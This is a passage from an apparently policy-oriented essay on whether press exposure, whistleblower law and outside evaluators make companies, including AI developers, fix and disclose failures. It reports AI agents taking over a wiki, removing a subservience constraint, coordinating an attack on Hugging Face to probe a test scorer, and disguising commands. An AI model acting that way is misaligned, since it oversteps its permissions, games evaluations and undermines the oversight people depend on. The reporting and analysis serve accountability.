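Customers may leave a company after bad press. A draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) cites research that found BP's sales and profit margins fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Business customers can react too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after the US government publicised safety violations there. Investors may sell their shares, and staff may resign or demand changes. Victims may learn from a news story that they have grounds to sue, and a regulator may find it harder to keep ignoring a problem. Companies that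 haven't been in the news may also fix faults to avoid being the next story.

As with disaster relief, the effects of press coverage on companies are hard to measure because the worst cases get both the most coverage and the strongest reaction. Economists studying other industries have therefore looked for cases where coverage varied for reasons unrelated to what the company had done.

### Foreign newspapers in Russia

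One such case comes from Russia between 1999 and 2002, when company insiders often cheated other shareholders. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Zingales summarises a 2008 study he published with Alexander Dyck and Natalya Volchkova. The investment fund Hermitage owned shares in some of these companies and took stories about abuses to the press, so abuses at those companies got more coverage than similar abuses elsewhere. The economists used the fund's holdings to isolate the part of the coverage that didn't depend on how bad the abuse was.

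Each additional article in the *Financial Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* about a Russian company's abuse raised by five percentage points the chance that the company would reverse it. The articles seem to have worked partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing Russian regulators to act. Foreign coverage can therefore partly make up for a weak domestic press, at least where companies want foreign money.

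Hermitage could also have complained to regulators or confronted managers directly. If it did so more at companies whose shares it held, the estimated effect of newspaper coverage would include some of the effect of that lobbying.

Zingales adds that coverage works only when a company has broken a widely accepted norm. Meta's chatbot rules broke such a norm. They allowed romantic role-play with children, which hardly anyone would have defended, and Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. People agree much less about what a developer owes the public when its agents misbehave without hurting anyone. OpenAI and Google could each describe a breakout in a way that made staying silent sound reasonable.

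### When a local newspaper closes

If the threat of exposure restrains companies, they should behave worse when that threat recedes. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) tested this with 26,450 violations at 10,647 American factories, shops and other facilities between 2000 and 2017. The violations ranged from pollution to fraud, and each had led to a penalty from one of 44 agencies.

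One study compared facilities in places that lost a newspaper with facilities in places that didn't. As a made-up example, if penalties rose by 20% in the first group and 5% in the second over the same years, the method would attribute the difference of 15 percentage points to the closure. In the real data, closures raised the number of violations by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% over the next three years. This suggests that violations became more serious rather than much more frequent.

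Heese and colleagues could count only the violations that agencies had caught. Reporters sometimes help agencies catch them, so the true increase was probably larger.

Local economic decline could also explain the effect, since it may both close newspapers and lead struggling businesses to cut corners. Heese and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this explanation. Within the same county, the effect was concentrated in facilities owned by more visible companies, which reporters were most likely to have been watching. The effect was also concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper. And it appeared when they looked only at closures predicted by the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers but would not obviously make factories less safe.

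Larger newspapers may have a similar effect. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior* finds that companies in Boston became more likely to misstate their finances after the *Wall Street Journal* closed its bureau there in 2009. This result comes from one city during a financial crisis, so it adds only a little to the evidence.

A 2008 study cited by Heese and colleagues found that press coverage of executives' pay didn't lead companies to change it. This fits Zingales's condition, since people disagree about how much pay is too much. Other researchers found that local newspapers slant their coverage in favour of local companies, which buy advertising from them.

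The leading AI developers are in no danger of losing press attention, but many of the hospitals, landlords and police forces that use AI systems are in towns where only one struggling newspaper is likely to ask how the software works. If the results on newspaper closures carry over to AI, press exposure will restrain these users least.

### Publicising what a regulator found

In both studies, reporters or investors had to find the misconduct or draw attention to it. In the published version of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) instead studied violations that government inspectors had already found and measured the added effect of publicity.

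The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States. OSHA and its state counterparts carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2016, in a country with 8 million workplaces. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but did not disclose the cutoff.

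A factory that OSHA fined $39,000 was probably about as dangerous as one it fined $41,000, but OSHA was supposed to issue a press release only about the second. So Johnson could compare what happened around factories on either side of the press-release cutoff. The 2017 draft reports no sign that inspectors or managers had moved fines across that cutoff, and no effect at other cutoffs that had no bearing on press releases.

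OSHA's offices often ignored the rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Later inspections of other facilities in the same sector and within 5 kilometres found 0.40 fewer violations on average. Since only about a quarter of the fines above the cutoff led to an additional press release, each release must have had about four times that effect:

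0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Facilities with a press release nearby had 73% fewer violations than comparable facilities without one, which averaged 2.3. Given the standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.9 violations. Even the low end is substantial for something as cheap as a press release.

The effect varied a great deal with distance, workers' bargaining power and the type of local newspaper.

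| Facilities in the same sector | Average violations per inspection | Estimated effect of a press release |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 2.3 | −1.7 |
| Within 50 km | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Within 10 km, more unionised areas | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| Within 10 km, less unionised areas | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 5–50 km away, main newspaper serves few postcodes | 2.6 | −1.3 |
| 5–50 km away, main newspaper serves many postcodes | 2.1 | −0.4 |

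Smaller newspapers were more likely to cover the releases, so the difference between the newspaper rows suggests that news coverage had an effect beyond that of the government's announcement.

According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), violations most likely fell after OSHA's press releases because bad publicity gives workers more leverage, and unions help them use it. The difference between more and less unionised areas points to this explanation. If managers had only been reacting to the news that OSHA was handing out large fines, they should have concentrated on the hazards that the releases described, but Johnson found that other kinds of violation fell just as much.

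Accidents that killed a worker or hospitalised several also fell, and companies could not have hidden these from inspectors nearly as easily as hazards. In the 2017 draft, facilities near one that OSHA had fined just above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections prompted by such accidents over the next three years.

Earlier research found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the same facility by 28% to 48%. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The draft put the minimum at 40, so the number depends heavily on the method. Inspectors had found violations and imposed similar fines on both sides of the cutoff, but other companies improved more when the public heard about the violations. Newspapers relied on the inspectors' findings and would have had far less to print without them. Under AI laws, an authority that keeps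 its incident reports secret gives up the effect of publicity on other companies.

OSHA's success may be hard to repeat with AI developers, though. A factory can install a missing guardrail and inspectors can return to check it, but many faults in AI agents have no such obvious remedy. The policy also surprised local managers in 2009, most of whom had never seen a neighbour in the news for safety violations. The leading AI developers already read about one another's failures every week, so one more story probably affects them less.

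Few researchers at AI companies belong to a union, but companies compete to hire them, which might give them the kind of bargaining power a union would. People who label data or moderate content for contractors have much less of it.

### How companies respond to AI incidents

AI companies seldom volunteer an account of what went wrong. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 4,743 reports about them. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that they think contain an official response from the organisation that built or used the system. The tagged set contained 163 reports covering 48 incidents (5% of the total). Richards and colleagues read these reports and found that only five were official statements that an organisation had volunteered. The rest were reactions from victims, legislators and other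 outsiders, or comments companies gave when a journalist or regulator asked.

Companies often responded to these reports by blaming someone else. When reporters accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher said the articles came from an outside supplier, which had assured the publisher that humans wrote them. When software for predicting sepsis made many more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer replied that customers could adapt the software to their own practice.

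The volunteered statements included blog posts from Microsoft and Google. Microsoft's was about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, and Google's was about its Gemini chatbot's pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The organisations promised to learn and improve, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the statements about what the organisations had learned or would do differently.

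Companies may have responded to the other incidents by repairing a fault without announcing it, or by publishing a statement that nobody submitted to the database. Richards and colleagues measured public explanations, which matter because other developers can learn from them, but an unannounced repair protects users just as well.

Legal pressure seems to have made companies take exposure more seriously. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents in which a company responded after a system it had both built and run harmed its users. In three, authorities held the company to account, including under existing trade and data protection laws. In the other four, the responses were mostly insubstantial, such as a brief acknowledgement or the temporary withdrawal of a feature.

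A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft gave Tay's users a blog post, but when its software harmed an organisation in a later incident, it opened an official inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations have more power than individual users to demand a proper answer. This explanation is plausible but rests on very few cases, and Microsoft may also have become more careful in the years between the two incidents.

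Exposure sometimes led lawmakers to act when there was no company to blame. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. The police had trouble investigating because they couldn't obtain the images. Parents organised, one victim lobbied politicians in Washington, and the state committed to drafting new laws. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Most of them involved deepfakes.

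A broader definition of a response gives a much higher figure. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the three public incident collections and used a language model to extract whatever anyone had reportedly done about the incident. They classified the responses in 6,893 entries (71%). This figure can't be compared directly with the 5% above because it includes actions by courts, regulators and others as well as companies.

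Popchanovska and colleagues began with an MIT list of measures for reducing AI risk, but much of what they found didn't fit it, so they added categories for corrections and restrictions, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. The new categories account for about 40% of the roughly 24,000 labels they assigned. The researchers warn that denial can prolong harm by delaying the information that regulators and courts need to act.

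They also warn that a reported response may be only a promise, and they didn't check whether anyone kept it. The two studies therefore show how organisations talk and act in public after an incident, but not whether the same failure happened again. Researchers could find out by adapting the method Eisensee and Strömberg used for disasters. They could compare AI failures that came to light on busy news days with similar ones from quiet days, then test the systems months later to see which ones the companies had fixed.

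### OpenAI after the wiki story

OpenAI's conduct in autumn 2026 is the best-documented example of an AI developer changing its practice after exposure. On 5 September, a day after the story broke, the company confirmed the takeover of the German wiki. It said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such behaviour and promised a framework within weeks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

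Eleven days later, OpenAI kept the promise. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the framework and the six cases released with it. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also introduced a process for reporting safety problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

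By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

The story very probably determined when OpenAI made its promise, because the promise came a day later, in the same statement that confirmed the incident. But OpenAI might have acted without the story. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already covered external reporting in its section on critical safety incidents. The Hugging Face attack in July had also put the company under pressure from politicians and regulators. And eleven days is a short time to write a disclosure policy from scratch, so staff may already have been working on one.

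The evidence is weaker for the individual cases. The story may have led OpenAI to publish a case from May that it already knew about, or to look for one it had not yet found. Reuters' sources had described resistance inside the company to a wider investigation, which would probably have turned up overlooked cases. But the Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI a strong reason to search its records.

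The framework fills a gap in the rules. Constantin points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI can now publish such a case without first deciding that it was a security breach. But the framework is voluntary, so the company still decides which cases qualify and can abandon it when reporters lose interest.

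None of this shows that OpenAI's agents misbehave less often, because the count of 19 cases doesn't account for how much the agents were used. The delay between an incident and its disclosure would be a better early test of change. Cases from May or June that came out between mid-September and mid-October were two and a half to five and a half months old. If OpenAI publishes incidents from later months within a few weeks, its practice will have changed as well as its policy.

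### Whether exposure makes companies less candid

A critic could accept everything above and still think that exposure does harm overall, because companies learn to protect themselves from embarrassment. A simple calculation shows when this might happen. Suppose that disclosing a failure costs a company *D*. If it hides the failure, there is a chance *p* that outsiders will find out, and the scandal will then cost it *H*. A company that cares only about its costs will disclose if

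*D* < *pH*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosing a failure costs a company £10 million and a discovered cover-up costs it £30 million. If the chance of discovery is 0.2, hiding the failure costs £6 million on average, so the company hides it. If better reporting raises the chance to 0.4, hiding it costs £12 million on average, so the company discloses it.

But the company could also choose never to investigate. Its managers can't cover up something they don't know about, so if an outsider discovered the failure, it might cost the company only the £10 million of an ordinary scandal. With no internal report to leak, the chance of discovery might be 0.3, which makes the average cost £3 million. In this example, aggressive reporting stops the company from hiding failures it knows about, but never investigating is still its cheapest option. A law that required companies to monitor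 their systems, and penalised them for failing to, could change that.

There is little direct evidence that exposure leads AI companies to keep fewer records. McGregor observes that a candid record of harm would help a victim's lawyer, which explains why companies might avoid writing one, but a lawsuit can arise without any press coverage. Richards and colleagues found no sign that developers had submitted any of the tagged responses themselves, even though the AI Incident Database had encouraged them to. This shows that companies don't share much, but they may have kept quiet before any press exposure. Johnson's results don't answer the question either, because OSHA publicised its own inspectors' findings and didn't rely on factories to report themselves.

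There is better evidence that exposure can reward public relations over repair. Richards and colleagues collected vague statements, and Popchanovska and colleagues needed a category for avoidance and denial in their study. Johnson also cites a theoretical argument that a company that has lost its reputation may have little reason to improve if it will get few chances to show that it has changed. The facilities that OSHA named, however, seemed to have fewer violations at later inspections. But the sample was small, and the effect was no longer statistically clear when Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents.

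The effect on neighbouring facilities was much clearer and involved real repairs. One difference from AI companies is that inspectors could visit a factory and count violations. When nobody can check whether an AI company has fixed a fault, a reassuring statement may satisfy reporters as well as a repair would.

The remaining objection is that exposure hurts companies that disclose failures more than companies that hide them. Coverage of OpenAI offers some support for this. Fortune and Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, both described incidents as "rogue", although OpenAI had volunteered the cases. A ranking of developers by the number of incidents they had published would probably place OpenAI among the worst, when it may only have searched harder or published more. But bad headlines hurt a company only if someone acts on them, and there is no good evidence yet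 of how many customers or investors did.

Hiding a failure can also badly hurt a company. Cruise suffered far more for what it left out of its account of the San Francisco crash than it would have from an honest first report. OpenAI kept publishing cases for at least a month after the first batch of bad headlines, so the coverage did not immediately silence it. Its competitors may have learned to stay quiet, but this is hard to detect because a company that decides to say nothing leaves no record of the decision.

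Some of the unfairness arises because disclosure is optional. If every large developer had to publish its breakouts on the same terms, a company would no longer stand out just for being candid. In the meantime, reporters could help by saying prominently whether a company disclosed an incident voluntarily or admitted it only after someone else found it.

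## What reporters need to reach failures inside AI companies

To tell whether a company disclosed an incident voluntarily, a reporter has to know when the company learned of it, and usually only the company's own records show that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took questions from journalists on 23 July 2026, two days after the company admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman dodged questions about the attack, saying that OpenAI was still investigating, and that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. The journalists were free to ask and to publish what they found, but OpenAI didn't have to answer.

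Press freedom mainly protects people who already have something to publish. In the United States, the First Amendment stops the government from censoring a story about a training run, but it doesn't give anyone the right to see it. How much this lack of access matters depends on where the evidence is.

| Evidence | Who has it | How a reporter could get it |
|---|---|---|
| A released model's answers | Anyone with an account | Test the model |
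| Harm to a user | The user or the user's family | Interviews and saved conversations |
| Agents' traces on other websites | Anyone who thinks to look | Search, usually with a programmer's help |
| Claims in a lawsuit | The court, and the public unless a judge seals them | Read the filings |
| A public body's AI system | The public body and its supplier | A freedom-of-information request |
| Internal tests, training runs and agents' logs | The developer | An inside source, or a report that the developer agrees to publish |

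Volunteers could piece together much of the German wiki story because the agents had written on a public site. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a message board inside OpenAI's own systems, where no volunteer could have found it.

### What OpenAI asked its leavers to sign

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. Vox reported the terms in May 2024, and within a week OpenAI began releasing former staff from them. Whistleblower law had offered Kokotajlo very little, so the releases were a clear success for the press. They also made later reporting easier, because more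 former employees could talk.

OpenAI released most former employees from non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism even of things that are already public. It kept its non-disclosure clauses, so they still couldn't reveal confidential information. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

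Staff can also lose their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may conclude that objecting is risky and keep quiet.

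### Whom a whistleblower may tell

California's SB 53 protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a breach of the law to the authorities, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents are also protected when they report dangers that break no law, but only if the danger comes from what the law calls a "catastrophic risk". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small to qualify. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

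The law also addresses some of the problems that OpenAI's contracts exposed. Its text, on CounselStack, bars developers from enforcing a contract that stops these employees from making protected reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and tell the board about reports every quarter. A company could probably still work out who sent a report if few people were allowed to use the channel.

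Late amendments weakened SB 53, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. One change removed protections for contractors, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This is a large gap because developers often hire contractors to attack models to find weaknesses. Employees of outside testing companies aren't protected either, so the law would not have helped an employee of Irregular who wanted to report that Gemini had broken into three real companies.

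The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that SB 53 treats as large, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. An employee who sued could win far more in damages, but would have to find a lawyer and perhaps spend years in court.

Congress has considered broader protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists the remedies as getting the job back and double the lost pay, and shows that the bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act also has whistleblower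 provisions, but it would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In October, Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced another bill, which would protect workers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission regulates.

Reporters most need these laws to protect people who talk to the press. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent, and Grassley's bill protects disclosures to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own managers. An OpenAI employee who told Reuters about the wiki would therefore have had little protection under either. SB 53 might not even have protected a report to California's Attorney General, because the takeover, like the other breakouts, probably fell outside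 the law's definitions. The employee would have needed some other breach to report, such as a failure to follow OpenAI's published safety framework.

The EU's whistleblower directive goes further. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It also protects people who go public, in two main situations. One is when they have told the authorities and nothing adequate has happened within three months (six in some cases). The other is when they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would ignore the report or expose them to retaliation. The directive mostly covers breaches of EU law, though, and may not help an engineer whose contract is governed by California law.

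OpenAI stayed silent about the wiki for about 11 weeks. A source who followed the ordinary European procedure, which makes people go to the authorities first, would still have been in its three-month wait when the story came out. There is a reasonable case for this requirement, because a reporter may not understand that a detail would help attackers, and a mistaken accusation is easier to correct in private.

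### Keeping a source secret

Because the law gives them little protection, most sources inside AI companies depend on anonymity. No US federal law lets reporters refuse to name a source, although many states, including California, have such laws. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew rules that had limited its use of reporters' records in leak investigations. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone and computers while investigating a government contractor. The case did not concern AI, but a source at a company with defence contracts might well hesitate to talk to a reporter after reading about it.

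A company can't search a reporter's home, but it can check which employees opened a document, and it can use the courts. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said the company had demanded a list of the journalists and former employees his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Whatever the motive, such a list could identify people who had spoken in confidence.

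Reporters are also more likely to learn of an incident when more people know about it. Suppose each of those people independently has a 5% chance of talking to a reporter, a figure invented for illustration. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one talks is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If ten know, it is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the company has only ten people to suspect. Developers have good reasons to restrict access to their strongest models, which thieves and foreign governments would like to steal, but the restrictions also leave reporters with fewer potential sources.

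### Public records and technical help

Reporters have better legal tools when a public body uses the AI. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, used public-records requests to investigate a model that the city of Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud checks. It obtained the model and its training data. Working with *WIRED* in 2023, its reporters ran made-up people through the model, changing one characteristic at a time. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score.

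Freedom-of-information laws apply to public bodies, so reporters cannot use them to request records from OpenAI or Google. A request to a regulator may also fail, because the laws usually exempt trade secrets, and California, New York and Illinois exempt AI incident reports. Such requests are therefore most useful for failures like the Dutch benefits scandal and least useful for breakouts.

The Rotterdam investigation also needed people who could run the model and interpret its scores. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, mainly about newsrooms' own use of generative AI, treats this kind of knowledge as part of press freedom. It argues that journalists who don't understand a technology depend on its makers to tell them what has gone wrong. The same is true of reporters who investigate AI companies. A newsroom without its own specialists can work with outside ones, as Reuters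 did when four researchers brought it the wiki story, but then it has to wait for them to come forward.

### Money, lawsuits and secrecy

Few newspapers can afford to wait for long. The number of newsroom jobs at American newspapers fell by more than half between 2008 and 2020, according to the Pew Research Center, and the *Washington Post* cut about a third of its staff in February 2026. Money problems are closing news outlets in nearly a third of the world's countries, according to a summary of the 2025 World Press Freedom Index by GIJN (2025), a network of investigative journalists. The earlier finding that companies' penalties rose after local newspapers closed suggests that these losses also harm people outside the news business.

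A lawsuit can do a lot of damage to a small organisation even if the organisation's reporting is accurate. In 2023 X, Musk's social network, sued Media Matters, a campaign group that had reported finding advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Media Matters laid off staff the following year and said the legal attacks against it were to blame. X has since merged with xAI, which makes Grok. American defamation law favours publishers, because a public figure who sues has to prove that the publisher knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. But a newspaper still has to pay its lawyers while it defends the case.

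National security gives governments another reason, sometimes a good one, to keep AI failures secret. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Publishing exactly how to exploit a weakness in cryptography could help criminals read private messages. But secrecy could also hide a company's carelessness, and a reporter without access to the details would struggle to tell whether the secrecy was justified.

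The campaign group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) ranks 180 countries in its World Press Freedom Index. In 2026 the United States fell seven places to 64th. Raw Story's *'Pouring gasoline on the fire'* reports that this was its lowest rank ever and that RSF's reasons included threats to charge journalists with treason. France, home of the AI developer Mistral, came 25th. China was 178th in 2025. GIJN (2026) reported that legal protection got worse in more than 60% of countries.

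The index is a poor guide to how well reporters can cover AI companies. It combines political, economic, legal and social conditions with journalists' safety, and a reporter covering OpenAI in San Francisco faces very different circumstances from one covering the White House. Reporters at American and international outlets exposed many of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 while the country's rank was falling. The decline matters more for stories involving the government, which will become more common as the government buys more AI and supervises the companies that make it.

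### Deals and lawsuits between publishers and AI companies

Many publishers also do business with the companies they investigate. AI companies want news articles to train their models and answer users' questions, and publishers want the money. The Associated Press signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in July 2023. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed one in May 2024 that the *Journal* said could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or roughly 0.6% of News Corp's revenue. A struggling publisher might depend far more on such a deal.

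The *New York Times* instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Other newspapers have since brought similar cases.

In the known cases, publishers have reported unfavourable news about AI companies that pay them, despite the worry that they would go easy on those companies, much as local newspapers have been found to favour their advertisers. Reuters licensed its news to Meta in October 2024 and exposed Meta's chatbot rules ten months later. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissal of OpenAI's safety executive despite News Corp's deal with OpenAI. According to a senator's letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), *Time*, which also licenses its journalism to OpenAI, quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that incidents related to the Hugging Face attack had "been happening for a while".

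These stories prove that a deal doesn't always silence a newspaper, but they can't show how many stories editors dropped or softened, because readers see only what editors publish. A better test would compare a newspaper's coverage of its AI partner with its coverage of other AI companies, before and after the deal. If a newspaper's investigations of OpenAI halved after it signed a deal with the company while its investigations of Google held steady, and newspapers without deals showed no such change, the deal would be a likely cause. Until somebody makes this comparison, the effect of the deals on coverage is unknown.

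Lawsuits could bias coverage in the other direction, since a newspaper that is suing OpenAI benefits when OpenAI looks bad. They also give the newspaper's lawyers access to records that its reporters can't get. In the *Times* case, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The newspapers' lawyers and experts may search these for copied articles, but confidentiality rules prevent them from sharing the conversations with the newsroom. In 2024 OpenAI in turn asked the court for *Times* reporters' notes and interview records, arguing that it needed them to establish how much of the work was original.

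### Evaluators who get inside

Developers have invited a few outsiders to read their logs, including the METR and Redwood Research staff who reviewed the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. A reporter outside the company could not have found out why. The researchers read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

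Even with the transcripts, a newsroom would have had trouble analysing them. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI gave them free and which might otherwise pay four reporters for a year. Because there was too much to read, they relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". One of these described an attacking agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also disguised a command it had run, though only on a small scale. A newspaper that received the files from a leaker could hardly use OpenAI's own models to analyse them without risking its source.

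OpenAI set the limits of the review. The review formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. It left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own computers, and the company's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the researchers' private version had more than 100. The researchers couldn't question the model most responsible for the attack, which OpenAI had shut down and closed to its own staff as well.

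Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said more generally that groups like METR can enter a company only with its permission, so they have to consider whether a harsh report will end their access. He wanted dozens of investigators who had no relationship with the company to protect and could take as much time as they needed.

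The researchers had partly answered this in their report. They took no payment, and their original two days at OpenAI grew to six because the company invited them back, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in its data. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They stand by their findings, but they admit in a footnote that worrying about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement while they drafted and negotiated the text.

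That footnote supports Krueger's criticism better than anything an outsider could have said. The footnote and the unflattering findings are also reasons to trust the report, since researchers who wanted to please OpenAI would probably have left the footnote out. The limits on scope did more damage because the researchers, however honest about the week they studied, could say nothing about what happened on OpenAI's computers the week after.

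METR has done more work of this kind. Its list of updates includes a three-week test, in October 2026, of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, which found several new weaknesses. In November it published an assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR about what the evidence showed, much as they have to trust a newspaper about an anonymous source, though a newspaper, unlike METR, doesn't need the company's permission to publish.

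An investigator with legal powers wouldn't need permission either. Fortune (2026) called for a regulator that could make AI companies cooperate and hand over evidence, as air-crash investigators can. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim et al., 2026) reported that by early December Congress had three serious bills before it to create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, and that California had proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. The White House had gone further and given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors whom a company chooses and pays would have even more reason to stay on good terms with it than METR does, because METR takes no funding from AI companies.
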